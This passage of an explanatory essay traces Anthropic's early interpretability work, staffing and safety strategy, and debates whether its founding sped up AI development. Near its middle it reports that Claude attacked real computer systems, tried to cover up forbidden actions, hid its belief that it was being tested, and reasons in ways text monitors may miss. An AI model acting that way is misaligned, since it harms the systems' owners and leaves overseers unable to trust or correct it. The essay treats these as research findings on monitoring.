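The favorable results also call for some caution, because the researchers compared many versions of their training data on the same few tests, and the winning version may suit those tests unusually well. That concern is less worrying because the winning version also beat the alternatives in an older version of the automated audit. Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the original tests, but Kutasov and colleagues said they couldn't rule out harmful behavior in situations they hadn't tested. They also didn't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

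In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

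## How did interpretability research carry over?

Chris Olah moved to Anthropic without the rest of OpenAI's interpretability team. He and a new group there kept the old team's aim of reverse engineering neural networks, but studied language models instead of image models.

### Features and circuits in image models

Olah's team at OpenAI did much of its work on InceptionV1, a Google network that identifies objects in photographs. The network has layers of neurons. Each neuron calculates one number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. The activation is high for some patterns in a picture and low for others.

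The researchers first looked for features, which are properties of the picture that neurons respond to, such as a curve at a certain angle. Then they studied the parameters that connect the neurons, to see how the network builds one feature from others. They called a set of connected features a circuit. *Zoom In* describes a neuron that responds to cars because it gets input from neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies. It activates most when the windows are at the top and the wheels at the bottom.

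The study of multimodal neurons, published in March 2021 after the split, examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Because neurons like this responded to both objects and writing, a written label could easily make CLIP misclassify an object. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

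*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., December 2021) was an attempt to do for language models what the Circuits articles had done for InceptionV1. It had the same format, a long web page full of interactive diagrams. Anthropic's site for these articles, the Transformer Circuits Thread, is named after the earlier series and publishes comments and replications by outside researchers, a practice that Distill had tried. Olah led the project, drafted the article and drew the illustrations.

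The other three core researchers were Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson, none of whom had written any of OpenAI's interpretability papers. They and Olah stayed in touch with his old colleagues, and thanked Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata for their support and Jeff Wu for detailed feedback.

### Reverse engineering a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which work differently from InceptionV1. A transformer first turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then uses the list to calculate an amount to add to each number. Elhage and colleagues called this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

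Transformers have two kinds of layer. Attention layers contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers contain neurons and work on each token separately. The researchers had made little progress with MLP layers, so they built toy models without them. These had at most two attention layers, while GPT-3 has 96 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer.

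A model with no layers knows only the current token. The best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one attention layer, the scores for the next token are, in simplified form:

scores = U·E·t + Σ aⱼ × U·V·E·tⱼ

Here t is the current token and tⱼ is any token so far. E turns a token into numbers, and U turns numbers into scores. Each head has its own aⱼ, the share of its attention that goes to tⱼ, and its own V, which determines what it copies from tⱼ. The sum covers every head and every token so far.

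Because the formula is a sum, the researchers could study each part on its own. They could work out from the parameters where each head's attention goes and what effect the copied information has. They found that the heads had learned patterns of three tokens with a gap after the first. For example, if "keep" came earlier and the current token is "in", a head makes "mind" more likely.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also describes an odd error in attention heads. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This is because the head's attention depends on the earlier token and the current one, and its effect depends on the earlier token and the next one, but nothing in the head depends on all three together. The error would be hard to explain without looking inside the model.

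This is a complete explanation in the sense that no step of the calculation remains mysterious. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of one head's effects has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding to knowing how to query a database too large for anyone to hold in their head.

### How an induction head completes a phrase

In a model with two attention layers, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. In the toy models, this mainly served to form induction heads, which Olah discovered. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will follow again.

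Suppose the text so far is "Mary had a little lamb Mary had a", with each word as one token. At each position, a head in the first layer records the preceding token.

| Position | Token | Preceding token on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary | None |
| 2 | had | Mary |
| 3 | a | had |
| 4 | little | a |
| 5 | lamb | little |
| 6 | Mary | lamb |
| 7 | had | Mary |
| 8 | a | had |

The model now has to predict the ninth token, and the second layer's induction head does the following:

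1. It takes the current token, "a", and calculates a query, a list of numbers that matches records of "a".
2. It compares the query with the record at each position. Only position 4 matches, because "little" is the only token that came after an "a".
3. It turns the match scores into shares of attention. If position 4 scores 8 and the other seven positions score 2, position 4 gets e^8 / (e^8 + 7e^2), or about 98%.
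4. It copies the token at position 4, which raises the score of "little" as the next token.

A one-layer model can't do this because position 4 has no record of what came before it. The model can still make "little" more likely because "little" appeared earlier and often follows "a" in English, but this is a cruder guess.

The researchers tested their explanation on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right positions. Olah later reported that a software bug had made the model in the article look simpler than it was. Two of its induction heads also used a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, but the article's account of the basic mechanism was correct.

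The bigger limitation was that the models studied had no MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in an ordinary transformer. Many attention heads also interact with those layers, so the researchers expected their method could explain less than a third of a real model.

### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

A language model usually predicts the end of a long passage better than the beginning, because it can use the text it has already seen. This is a form of in-context learning, which also includes GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size.

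"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by subtracting a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text from its average loss on the 500th. In the larger models the result was about −0.4, so the probability of the correct token was typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers, including small ones with and without MLP layers and a series with up to 13 billion parameters. It compared copies of each model saved during training and found that in-context learning improved suddenly early on in every model with more than one layer. Induction heads formed at the same time, and the loss curve had a visible bump.

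Induction heads and the sudden improvement in in-context learning could have had a common cause, so the researchers also intervened in two ways. First, they changed the design of some small models so that a single layer could form induction heads. One-layer models then improved suddenly as well, and two-layer models did so earlier. Second, they switched off attention heads one at a time in trained small models. In those without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning depended on induction heads.

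For small attention-only models, this is strong evidence of cause and effect. The evidence is weaker for small models with MLP layers, because the neurons may also contribute to the ability. The researchers did not switch off heads in the large models, so the evidence there is mostly that the heads and the ability appeared together, and other mechanisms could have formed in the same period.

Some heads in the large models did more than copy literally. In the 13-billion-parameter model, some of the heads that passed the test with repeated random tokens also matched words across languages. Given a sentence in English and then in French, such a head could find the place in the English sentence that corresponded to the next French word. This makes the general claim more plausible, but a few examples can't show how much of the model's in-context learning works this way. Olsson and colleagues called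 their evidence for large models preliminary and indirect.

### What did the scaling researchers bring to it?

At OpenAI, separate teams had worked on scaling and interpretability. All five researchers from the scaling-law paper who moved to Anthropic are also listed on its first interpretability paper. Anthropic listed most of its technical staff on such papers, so the contribution notes are a better guide to who did what. They credit Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei with important insights into the framework, and Amodei with much of its high-level framing. Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Brown also led the work on the training software. The published examples were small, but the researchers had developed their ideas partly through experiments on large models.

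The study of induction heads combined the scaling group's method of training a series of models and watching their loss with Olah's method of looking inside them. It also found a sudden change in ability that researchers could trace to a change inside the network, the kind of result Amodei had hoped a laboratory working with large models would produce.

In March 2022 he told the Future of Life Institute that he hoped to find a few patterns that recur and make everything simpler, rather than make "some giant atlas" of what each of a hundred billion parameters means. He compared this to biology, where a brain looks hopelessly complicated until one notices that it is made of neurons that send electrical signals. He said induction heads were the best example so far because they appeared in both small and large models. But he warned against overrating them, and said that such patterns might become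 harder to find as models grew more complicated.

Amodei also had a less ambitious reason for doing interpretability, one that didn't require understanding the whole model. Suppose one safety method catches 90% of the bad things a model does. A second method that also catches 90% adds nothing if it misses the same cases, but if its errors are unrelated, only 1% of the bad behavior gets past both. He expected interpretability and human feedback to fail in different ways because the first is based on a model's internals and the second on its answers.

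### From superposition to circuit tracing

The next problem was that some neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers had already found neurons like this in InceptionV1, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In language models, most neurons seemed to be like this. In June 2022 Anthropic's team published a new kind of MLP layer that made more neurons understandable, but it didn't solve the problem.

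Olah's group thought the cause was superposition, an idea *Zoom In* had introduced. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, so it stores each feature as a combination of several neurons. Two neurons, for example, can hold five features if each feature is a direction on a flat surface, 72 degrees from the next. Measuring one feature then picks up about 31% (the cosine of 72 degrees) of the strength of a neighboring one. That causes little trouble if the two rarely occur together. In 2022 the group trained toy models that stored features this way.

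If features are combinations of neurons, researchers need a way to separate them. Dictionary learning does this with a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which tries to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features while using only a few at a time. It minimizes:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

Here x is the model's activations, x̂ is the rebuilt version and fᵢ is the strength of each feature. The first term penalizes errors, the second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic's researchers split 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, many of which had a clear meaning, such as Arabic script. A year later they extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in commercial use.

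Circuit tracing then showed how the features were connected. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. The following month, a post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined a failed attempt to get around the model's safety training.

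This came close to the original aim of explaining a behavior from start to finish. But the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each explanation covered a single prompt. The explanations also described a simplified substitute for the model, which might work differently from the model itself.

### Did OpenAI's team misread its own evidence?

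Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field went wrong with the idea of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he returned to the circuit that he and Olah had found in 2019 and used to introduce the idea. A car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination of neurons. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other in print.

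He also found that ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's design, without changes to its size or training data, made at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main job and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. These figures depend on what counts as one job rather than two, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

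A test at Anthropic gives the idea some support. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text in open models. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also showed that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead of removing it.

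If Cammarata is right, Olah brought a good method from OpenAI to Anthropic but also a mistaken reading of one circuit, and researchers spent years building tools to undo superposition in networks that had little of it. The toy models show that superposition can happen, but not how common it is in real models. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks in 2026 about buying Goodfire or working with it.

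### The change of priorities in December 2026

By December 2025, some leading researchers had stopped trying to explain whole models. Nanda had moved to Google DeepMind, and that month Smith, Nanda and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making AGI go well.

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's main focus had historically been "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". The team now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

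This is partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. But Lindsey also gives reasons the company needs interpretability sooner. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only its text may miss more. Claude has also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find out why, investigators often need to know what was happening inside the model at the time.

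One of the newer tools translates a model's activations into ordinary language. Anthropic wrote in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that its team had learned a great deal from sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, but that "they don't speak for themselves". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

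In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used these descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked such findings with other methods. Anthropic now monitors its products with systems based on similar tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

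The research team for this tool included Wu and Daniel Ziegler, who had both worked on human feedback at OpenAI, and Dan Mossing, who had worked there with Cammarata on using language models to explain neurons. Anthropic's interpretability research was drawing on OpenAI's staff again years after Olah's move.

The founders' original bet has had mixed results. In 2022, Amodei hoped that recurring patterns would make large models simple enough to understand as a whole. Researchers have found such patterns, but the models are still too complex to understand that way. His belief that more capable models would help with safety research has held up better, since the new tool uses a language model to describe its own activations. His argument for a second, independent check has also held up better, because such a check matters more as models put less of their reasoning into words. But a model's descriptions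 of its own activations may share some of the faults they are supposed to reveal, so the two checks may be less independent than Amodei assumed in his 1% figure.

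## What work were Anthropic's first employees given?

Roughly half of Anthropic's first technical employees built and ran the infrastructure for training large language models, including the computing cluster and the training software. The others tested the models, trained them to behave better or tried to work out what was happening inside them. In March 2022, when the company had about 35 people, Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that it was "very bottle-necked on engineering talent".

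Anthropic's early papers are the best evidence of who did what. In the first alignment paper, Askell and colleagues credited six people as core researchers and three as core infrastructure contributors: Tom Henighan, Andy Jones and Nicholas Joseph. In their study of induction heads, Olsson and colleagues credited three people for research and four for infrastructure.

The company's April 2022 paper on human feedback describes the work of each of its 31 authors, six of whom were founders. Twelve of the other 25 worked wholly or mainly on the cluster, on pretraining, or on the software for training and running models. Nine of the 31 helped with pretraining, although the paper is about what developers do to a model afterwards.

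The table combines these notes with those in the interpretability papers and with interviews.

| Person | Background | Work in 2021 and early 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Nova DasSarma | System administrator for university research teams, then data engineer | Ran the cluster and its security |
| Tom Henighan | OpenAI, on scaling laws and GPT-3 | Pretraining, training data and, for a time, the cluster |
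| Nicholas Joseph | Robotics, then OpenAI's code models | Software for training large models efficiently |
| Danny Hernandez | OpenAI's Foresight team | Pretraining and the design of the training data |
| Andy Jones | Engineer, not from OpenAI | Software for reinforcement learning, with Ndousse |
| Kamal Ndousse | OpenAI's scholars and fellowship programs | Software for reinforcement learning, with Jones |
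| Ben Mann | OpenAI engineer, on GPT-3 | Led the building of the human-feedback interface |
| Jackson Kernion | Not from OpenAI | Managed the crowdworkers and ran most model comparisons |
| Amanda Askell | OpenAI policy staff | Designed tests and improved the feedback data |
| Yuntao Bai | Not from OpenAI | Ran most of the RLHF experiments |
| Deep Ganguli | Not from OpenAI | Led the collection of red-teaming data and tested for social harms |
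| Nelson Elhage | Not from OpenAI | Pretraining, interpretability and the software for studying models |
| Catherine Olsson | Research engineer at OpenAI and Google Brain, then Open Philanthropy | Studied neurons and attention heads, and advised on feedback data |
| Neel Nanda | Not from OpenAI | Worked out how attention heads combine |

### The pillar and the projects around it

Daniela Amodei's image of a central pillar with safety research wrapped around it also fit how the staff were divided. When the company trained a language model, one group studied its internal workings and another used human feedback to improve its answers. Others studied its likely effects on society and measured which properties appeared at which model sizes. These projects used the same models, so an engineer who made training faster or more reliable helped all of them.

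Dario Amodei compared large models to a computing cluster because he saw both as largely "neutral as to the direction that you would take". In his view, what mattered was how researchers used them. By this reasoning, engineers who had never thought about safety could contribute to it by doing ordinary engineering well. But they would have done much the same job at a company that cared only about products, so their tasks alone can't show that the pillar was safety work.

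He also thought a shared purpose prevented the fights over compute that are common when people each want to advance their own research agenda. People who trust one another to serve the same goal have less reason to fight. He said this while trying to attract recruits, and a company of 35 people is easier to keep in agreement than a large one.

The policy team was much smaller. In Stanford eCorner's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), Daniela Amodei recalled having one "basically since day one". In March 2022 she had said that 1.5 people worked on policy and another 1.5 on societal impacts, with one person split between the two. They were helping the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, with a framework for managing AI risks, and supporting efforts to give academics enough computing power to experiment with large models.

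### Training models in fixed steps

DasSarma told 80,000 Hours in March 2022 that many machine-learning experiments are simple ideas that take "pretty ridiculous engineering efforts" to run. Part of her job was to get as much useful computation as possible out of the cluster. She also had to protect the trained models, which are attractive to thieves because they are small files that can cost millions of dollars to produce.

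On this cluster, the staff pretrained the seven models that Askell and colleagues studied. Each was roughly four times the size of the one before. The models had the same proportions, so the number of layers largely determined the number of parameters. A common estimate is:

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

N is the number of parameters, and the width is the length of the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. Anthropic set the width at 128 times the number of layers, which gives:

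N ≈ 196,608 × layers³

Every model learned from 400 billion tokens, so the compute for each was proportional to its size.

| Layers implied by the formula | Parameters | Training compute, as a share of the largest model's |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 million | 0.03% |
| 6 | 42 million | 0.08% |
| 10 | 197 million | 0.4% |
| 16 | 810 million | 1.6% |
| 24 | 2.7 billion | 5% |
| 40 | 13 billion | 25% |
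| 64 | 52 billion | 100% |

The six smaller models together needed about a third as much compute as the largest one. Once the company had decided to train a model with 52 billion parameters, it could study trends across sizes with a fairly modest amount of extra compute. By the same calculation, the largest model took about 40% of the compute that OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

Joseph worked on the software for this kind of training. Before OpenAI, Joseph had spent years getting robots to locate an object, pick it up and drop it in a box. Training models to write code seemed "shockingly easy" by comparison. But in a May 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Joseph said that scaling is hard to do well the first time. If a larger model is no better than a smaller one, the cause may be a real limit or an engineer's mistake, and the results look the same either way.

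The founders' belief that scaling would continue probably affected daily work most in how people responded to disappointing training runs. People who expect scaling to continue will look for a mistake before accepting a disappointing run as evidence that it has stopped, and Anthropic needed engineers who could find such mistakes.

### Collecting feedback and repeating the tests

Mann's team built a chat window in which a person could ask a model for help with any written task, see two answers and choose one. Anthropic used nearly the same interface for three jobs. Staff compared two versions of a model, crowdworkers made the choices used to train preference models, and red-teamers tried to provoke harmful answers. Liane Lovitt helped design the red-teaming version.

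The crowdworkers tried things that the staff hadn't thought of. Daniela Amodei said that Anthropic's scientists tended to ask a model how it would take over the world. The crowdworkers asked which poison would kill a neighbor's dog. A model should refuse both requests, but the scientists' questions alone would have given the company a narrow idea of how people might misuse the model.

The founders' interest in scaling also meant more testing. For example, to measure how the long prompt that Askell and colleagues used affected a single test, someone had to run the test 14 times, with and without the prompt at each of seven model sizes. The staff also fine-tuned models on Python code and tested them, and Dawn Drain trained the code models for the human-feedback paper. Askell and colleagues shared some of their tests with other researchers through BIG-bench, a public collection.

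The repetition was useful because the results sometimes changed with model size. In the April 2022 paper, training from human feedback made small models less capable but mostly made large ones more capable. The paper argued that researchers may have needed nearly state-of-the-art models to learn the right lesson. A group with only small models might have concluded that alignment makes models less capable. But the effect reversed at around 10 billion parameters, far below the size of GPT-3, so this result justified using fairly large models but not the largest.

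### Garcon and PySvelte

Interpretability researchers need to read and change the numbers inside a model while it runs. They can do this with standard software if the model fits on one computer, but Anthropic's largest models did not. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool Anthropic's researchers used instead. Elhage wrote it with help from Chris Olah and from Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, two of the founders who had worked on scaling.

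A researcher who wanted to know what one neuron does would use Garcon as follows:

1. The researcher gives Garcon the location of a saved model. Garcon works out how many processors the model needs and starts it on them.
2. The researcher connects to the running model from an ordinary laptop program and attaches a probe, a small piece of code, to the layer that contains the neuron.
3. The researcher sends in some text. When the calculation reaches the probe, the code can record the neuron's activation or replace it, for example with zero.
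4. The researcher compares the model's predictions with and without the change.

Recording every activation would have been impractical. If its layers have the usual proportions, a model with 52 billion parameters has about 2 million neurons. At two bytes per number, their activations for a million tokens would fill about 4 terabytes. Garcon saved only what a researcher asked for, and could process activations in place. To find the ten tokens that activate a neuron most strongly, it could read through millions of passages and keep only the top ten so far.

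Garcon was only about 1,000 lines of code because it relied on the company's existing training software. By December 2021 the interpretability team was using it for nearly all its work, including on models small enough not to need it, and other teams had adopted it too. Garcon is good evidence that the founders' belief in scaling also affected interpretability. When the team published its first explanations, which covered models with at most two layers, it had already built this tool for the largest models the company might train.

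Olah wrote PySvelte, which the Transformer Circuits Thread describes as a bridge between Python and interactive web diagrams. Researchers used it to explore the results of their Python analyses visually. Anthropic released PySvelte's code, a description of Garcon, and about 15 hours of video lectures. Dario Amodei said that several institutions were already working on human feedback, but few people were trying to reverse engineer language models. He didn't want that research to depend on one team or one person.

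### Why work on several safety methods?

Anthropic could have put all its safety researchers on human feedback, its most developed method. Dario Amodei's argument for a second check whose errors are unrelated to the first's was also a reason to divide a small staff among several methods. If two methods each miss a share *p* of the bad things a model does, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

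*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

In Amodei's example, *p* is 0.1, and his figure of 1% requires *r* to be 0. If *r* is 0.5, the share rises to 5.5%. Amodei called this the "P-squared problem" and compared it to self-driving cars, which use both cameras and laser sensors so that one can catch what the other misses.

The formula also shows why starting a second method can be a better use of staff than improving the first. A single method would have to catch 99% of the bad behavior to match two unrelated methods that catch 90% each, and the last few percent are usually the hardest to catch.

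Amodei's examples of different methods were preference modeling, interpretability, testing models to characterize their behavior, and adversarial training, in which people try to break a model and developers train it to resist. In 2022 these methods were less independent than his argument required. The red-teaming conversations became training data for the preference models, and crowdworkers judged the answers for both, so a false but convincing answer could get past both methods. Interpretability was more independent because it didn't rely on anyone's opinion of the answers, but it was still far from catching 90% of the problems in a large model.

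### The engineers Anthropic advertised for

*AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic* (Jones, 2021) is a notice sent to a mailing list for women in machine learning on 29 November. In it, Jones asked for people who could write pull requests (proposed code changes) for the major machine-learning libraries, because "this is what all our research reduces to."

Jones made the case at greater length in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. Before GPT-3, safety researchers could do little more than predict what might go wrong with powerful AI. With GPT-3, they could experiment on a real system, but the experiments needed custom software, and some projects had millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety had learned to handle projects of that size.

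Jones wanted applicants who could add a feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library with a few weeks' work. They also needed thoughtful views on AI and the future, though there was no set answer. Experience with distributed systems, in which many computers share one task, was welcome but not required. Applicants didn't need a record of safety research either, since every engineer at Anthropic had been a very good software engineer before joining the field.

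In online comments, Jones gave three reasons such people were hard to find: many engineers didn't know the jobs existed, the company set a very high standard, and it wanted skills in numerical and distributed computing more than in machine learning. Jones thought someone who knew the right mathematics could learn enough machine learning in a few months.

Anthropic didn't strictly separate engineers from researchers. Jones wrote that some of the purest engineers had spent weeks studying learning curves, while one of the purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the code that lets programs on different computers call one another. Mann did both kinds of work, as a core research contributor to the first alignment paper and a core infrastructure contributor to the study of induction heads.

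By March 2022 the company was also looking for security engineers, interface designers, policy experts and operations staff. It had a residency program for people with a strong technical background in another field. Staff ran courses for one another, including an introduction to transformers for colleagues in policy and operations.

### Belief, friends or available talent?

The need for engineers doesn't by itself show that a belief in scaling shaped the jobs. Jones had heard of the same shortage from several other safety organizations, and recommended that engineers also apply to Redwood Research and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Redwood wasn't trying to build the largest models. Any group that experimented on language models in 2021 needed good software, whatever it believed about scaling.

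Some of the work is much harder to explain without the belief. Anthropic trained seven models in regular steps, repeated its tests on each, and built Garcon to handle models larger than those in its first interpretability paper. If it had only wanted an assistant to study, it could have trained one good model. Anthropic also trained its own models from the start, which is why so many of its first employees worked on pretraining.

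The belief may also have made the founders more willing to hire people from outside machine learning. Dario Amodei had written in his "Big Blob of Compute" memo that clever new techniques matter very little. If that is right, a company loses less by hiring an excellent systems engineer who has never invented a learning algorithm. None of the founders gave this reason in 2022, though, and the shortage of experienced people would also have made them more willing to hire outsiders.

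Friendship explains why Anthropic had so many physicists early on at least as well as their interest in scaling does. DasSarma said that Anthropic had a lot of physicists and that they probably liked the comparison between training large models and running a large physics experiment. But several of the founders were physicists who had known one another for years. In the conversation Anthropic published, Jared Kaplan, who had been a physics professor for about six years, said he moved into AI because he was bored and "wanted to hang out with more of my friends". He also thought he had helped recruit McCandlish.

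In the same conversation, one founder said that physicists are arrogant and therefore used to ambitious projects, while AI researchers had learned to distrust big ideas after earlier disappointments. This is a flattering account of the founders' own profession, given years later. In 2022 Daniela Amodei had given more practical reasons for hiring from other fields: it widened the pool of candidates and brought in people who thought differently. The first physicists probably came through friendships, and the company then kept hiring from other sciences because it worked and because few people had the exact experience it wanted.

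Olah had chosen the general direction of the research, but new employees changed some of the work and supplied much of the theory. Elhage found evidence that certain neurons manage a transformer's memory by acting on the running total that passes between its layers. This helped the interpretability team see that total as a channel through which the layers communicate, an idea central to the team's first paper. Olsson examined dozens of neurons and attention heads in detail. After leaving the company, Nanda recorded *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and in it singled out Olah, Elhage and Olsson among the people who had made the paper possible.

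Stanislav Fort brought a method from earlier research. It learns what normal requests look like and flags any that are very different, so it may be able to reject most harmful requests without having seen examples of them. Fort's experiments became a section of the April 2022 paper. Without him, the paper might well not have included the method, but its main experiments didn't depend on his.

Ethan Perez had a larger effect. He had already published a method in which one language model writes questions meant to provoke another. He commented on a draft of the April 2022 paper, which suggested that this approach might help with a model's worst behavior. By December, Perez was leading Anthropic's study of tests written by models. The team still followed the founders' practice of running tests on models of several sizes.

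## Did the move advance safety research or mainly speed up AI development?

The engineers who made Anthropic's safety experiments possible also built the models it sells in competition with OpenAI. Critics, many of whom work on AI safety, argue that the founders mainly took with them a program for building large models, and that a second company at the frontier pushed everyone to go faster.

### The case that the founders sped up AI

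Critics who argue that the move mainly sped up AI development start with the founders' work before Anthropic existed. Dario Amodei led the GPT-3 project, and four of the seven founders co-wrote the scaling-law paper, which any developer could use to predict how much better a bigger model would perform.

Karen Hao reports in her book that Amodei urged OpenAI to scale up language models as fast as possible but not to release them immediately. He expected the lead to give OpenAI time to work on safety. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of the best processors then available, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one model. Doctoral students at top universities considered ten a luxury at the time. Some colleagues argued for smaller steps. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao describes Amodei's position as accelerating the development of AI while restricting its adoption.

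The second half of that plan depended on people he didn't control. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, a month after publishing the paper on it. Critics conclude from GPT-3 and OpenAI's later commercial use of RLHF that a project started for safety can still mostly make AI more useful, and therefore more profitable.

Critics also object to the founding itself. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that they were "on a clock" because scaling laws implied that the cost of competing would keep rising. In Hao's view, Anthropic then differed from OpenAI only in style, since it pursued scale and kept secrets much as OpenAI did.

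### Did GPT-3 start the race?

The critics are right about who built GPT-3, but they have less evidence about what would have happened otherwise. Some have guessed that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that no other company was prepared to train such large models on text. The second claim is too strong, because other companies were also training larger models, though in smaller steps. NVIDIA had already trained one several times the size of GPT-2, while GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the largest earlier model of its kind.

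Hao's own reporting also indicates that GPT-3 had a mixed effect on competitors. It led DeepMind to put more resources into language models. But Google's leaders turned down a proposal from their head of AI research, Jeff Dean, to pool the company's efforts into one giant model, Meta's leaders weren't interested, and Chinese companies treated large models as one project among many. All of them changed course after ChatGPT, which OpenAI released almost two years after the founders had left. The founders still bear some responsibility, because they had worked on GPT-3 and RLHF, and ChatGPT combined a descendant of GPT-3 with RLHF.

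Paul Christiano has defended the early scaling with an argument about "hardware overhang". If developers hold back while chips keep improving, someone can later scale up all at once, and society gets less warning. He guessed that this effect outweighed all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Critics answer that early scaling doesn't simply use up a fixed stock of chips, because buying more leads manufacturers to make more, though nobody has measured either effect well.

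GPT-3 doesn't show whether *leaving* OpenAI was a mistake, because OpenAI had already built it and would have kept it if the founders had stayed.

### The founders' reply

The founders' best reply starts from Amodei's argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they are willing to hold one back. A company at the frontier can study the most advanced models and publish safety methods for others to use. If it also succeeds commercially, competitors can no longer claim that they can't afford to be careful. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top".

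He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

Amodei says that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension but that its record still supports the strategy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz responds that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. Mowshowitz also points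 out that, by Amodei's account, the strategy works to some extent for a company in second place. This is a serious problem for the founders because it weakens the case for leading the field, though not the case for having a company.

There is some evidence that competitors copy Anthropic. For example, OpenAI has used Anthropic's definition of an aligned model. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a mostly hostile analysis, CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

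### The Claude that Anthropic didn't release

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, the company said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress. It also said it had begun offering Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller.

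Holding back Claude was expensive, which is good evidence that the founders meant what they said about restraint, but much weaker evidence that restraint by one company slows the others. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and took the market that Claude might have opened. Hao has reported that rumors of an Anthropic chatbot helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to rush ChatGPT's release. If so, Anthropic added to the competition before it had sold anything.

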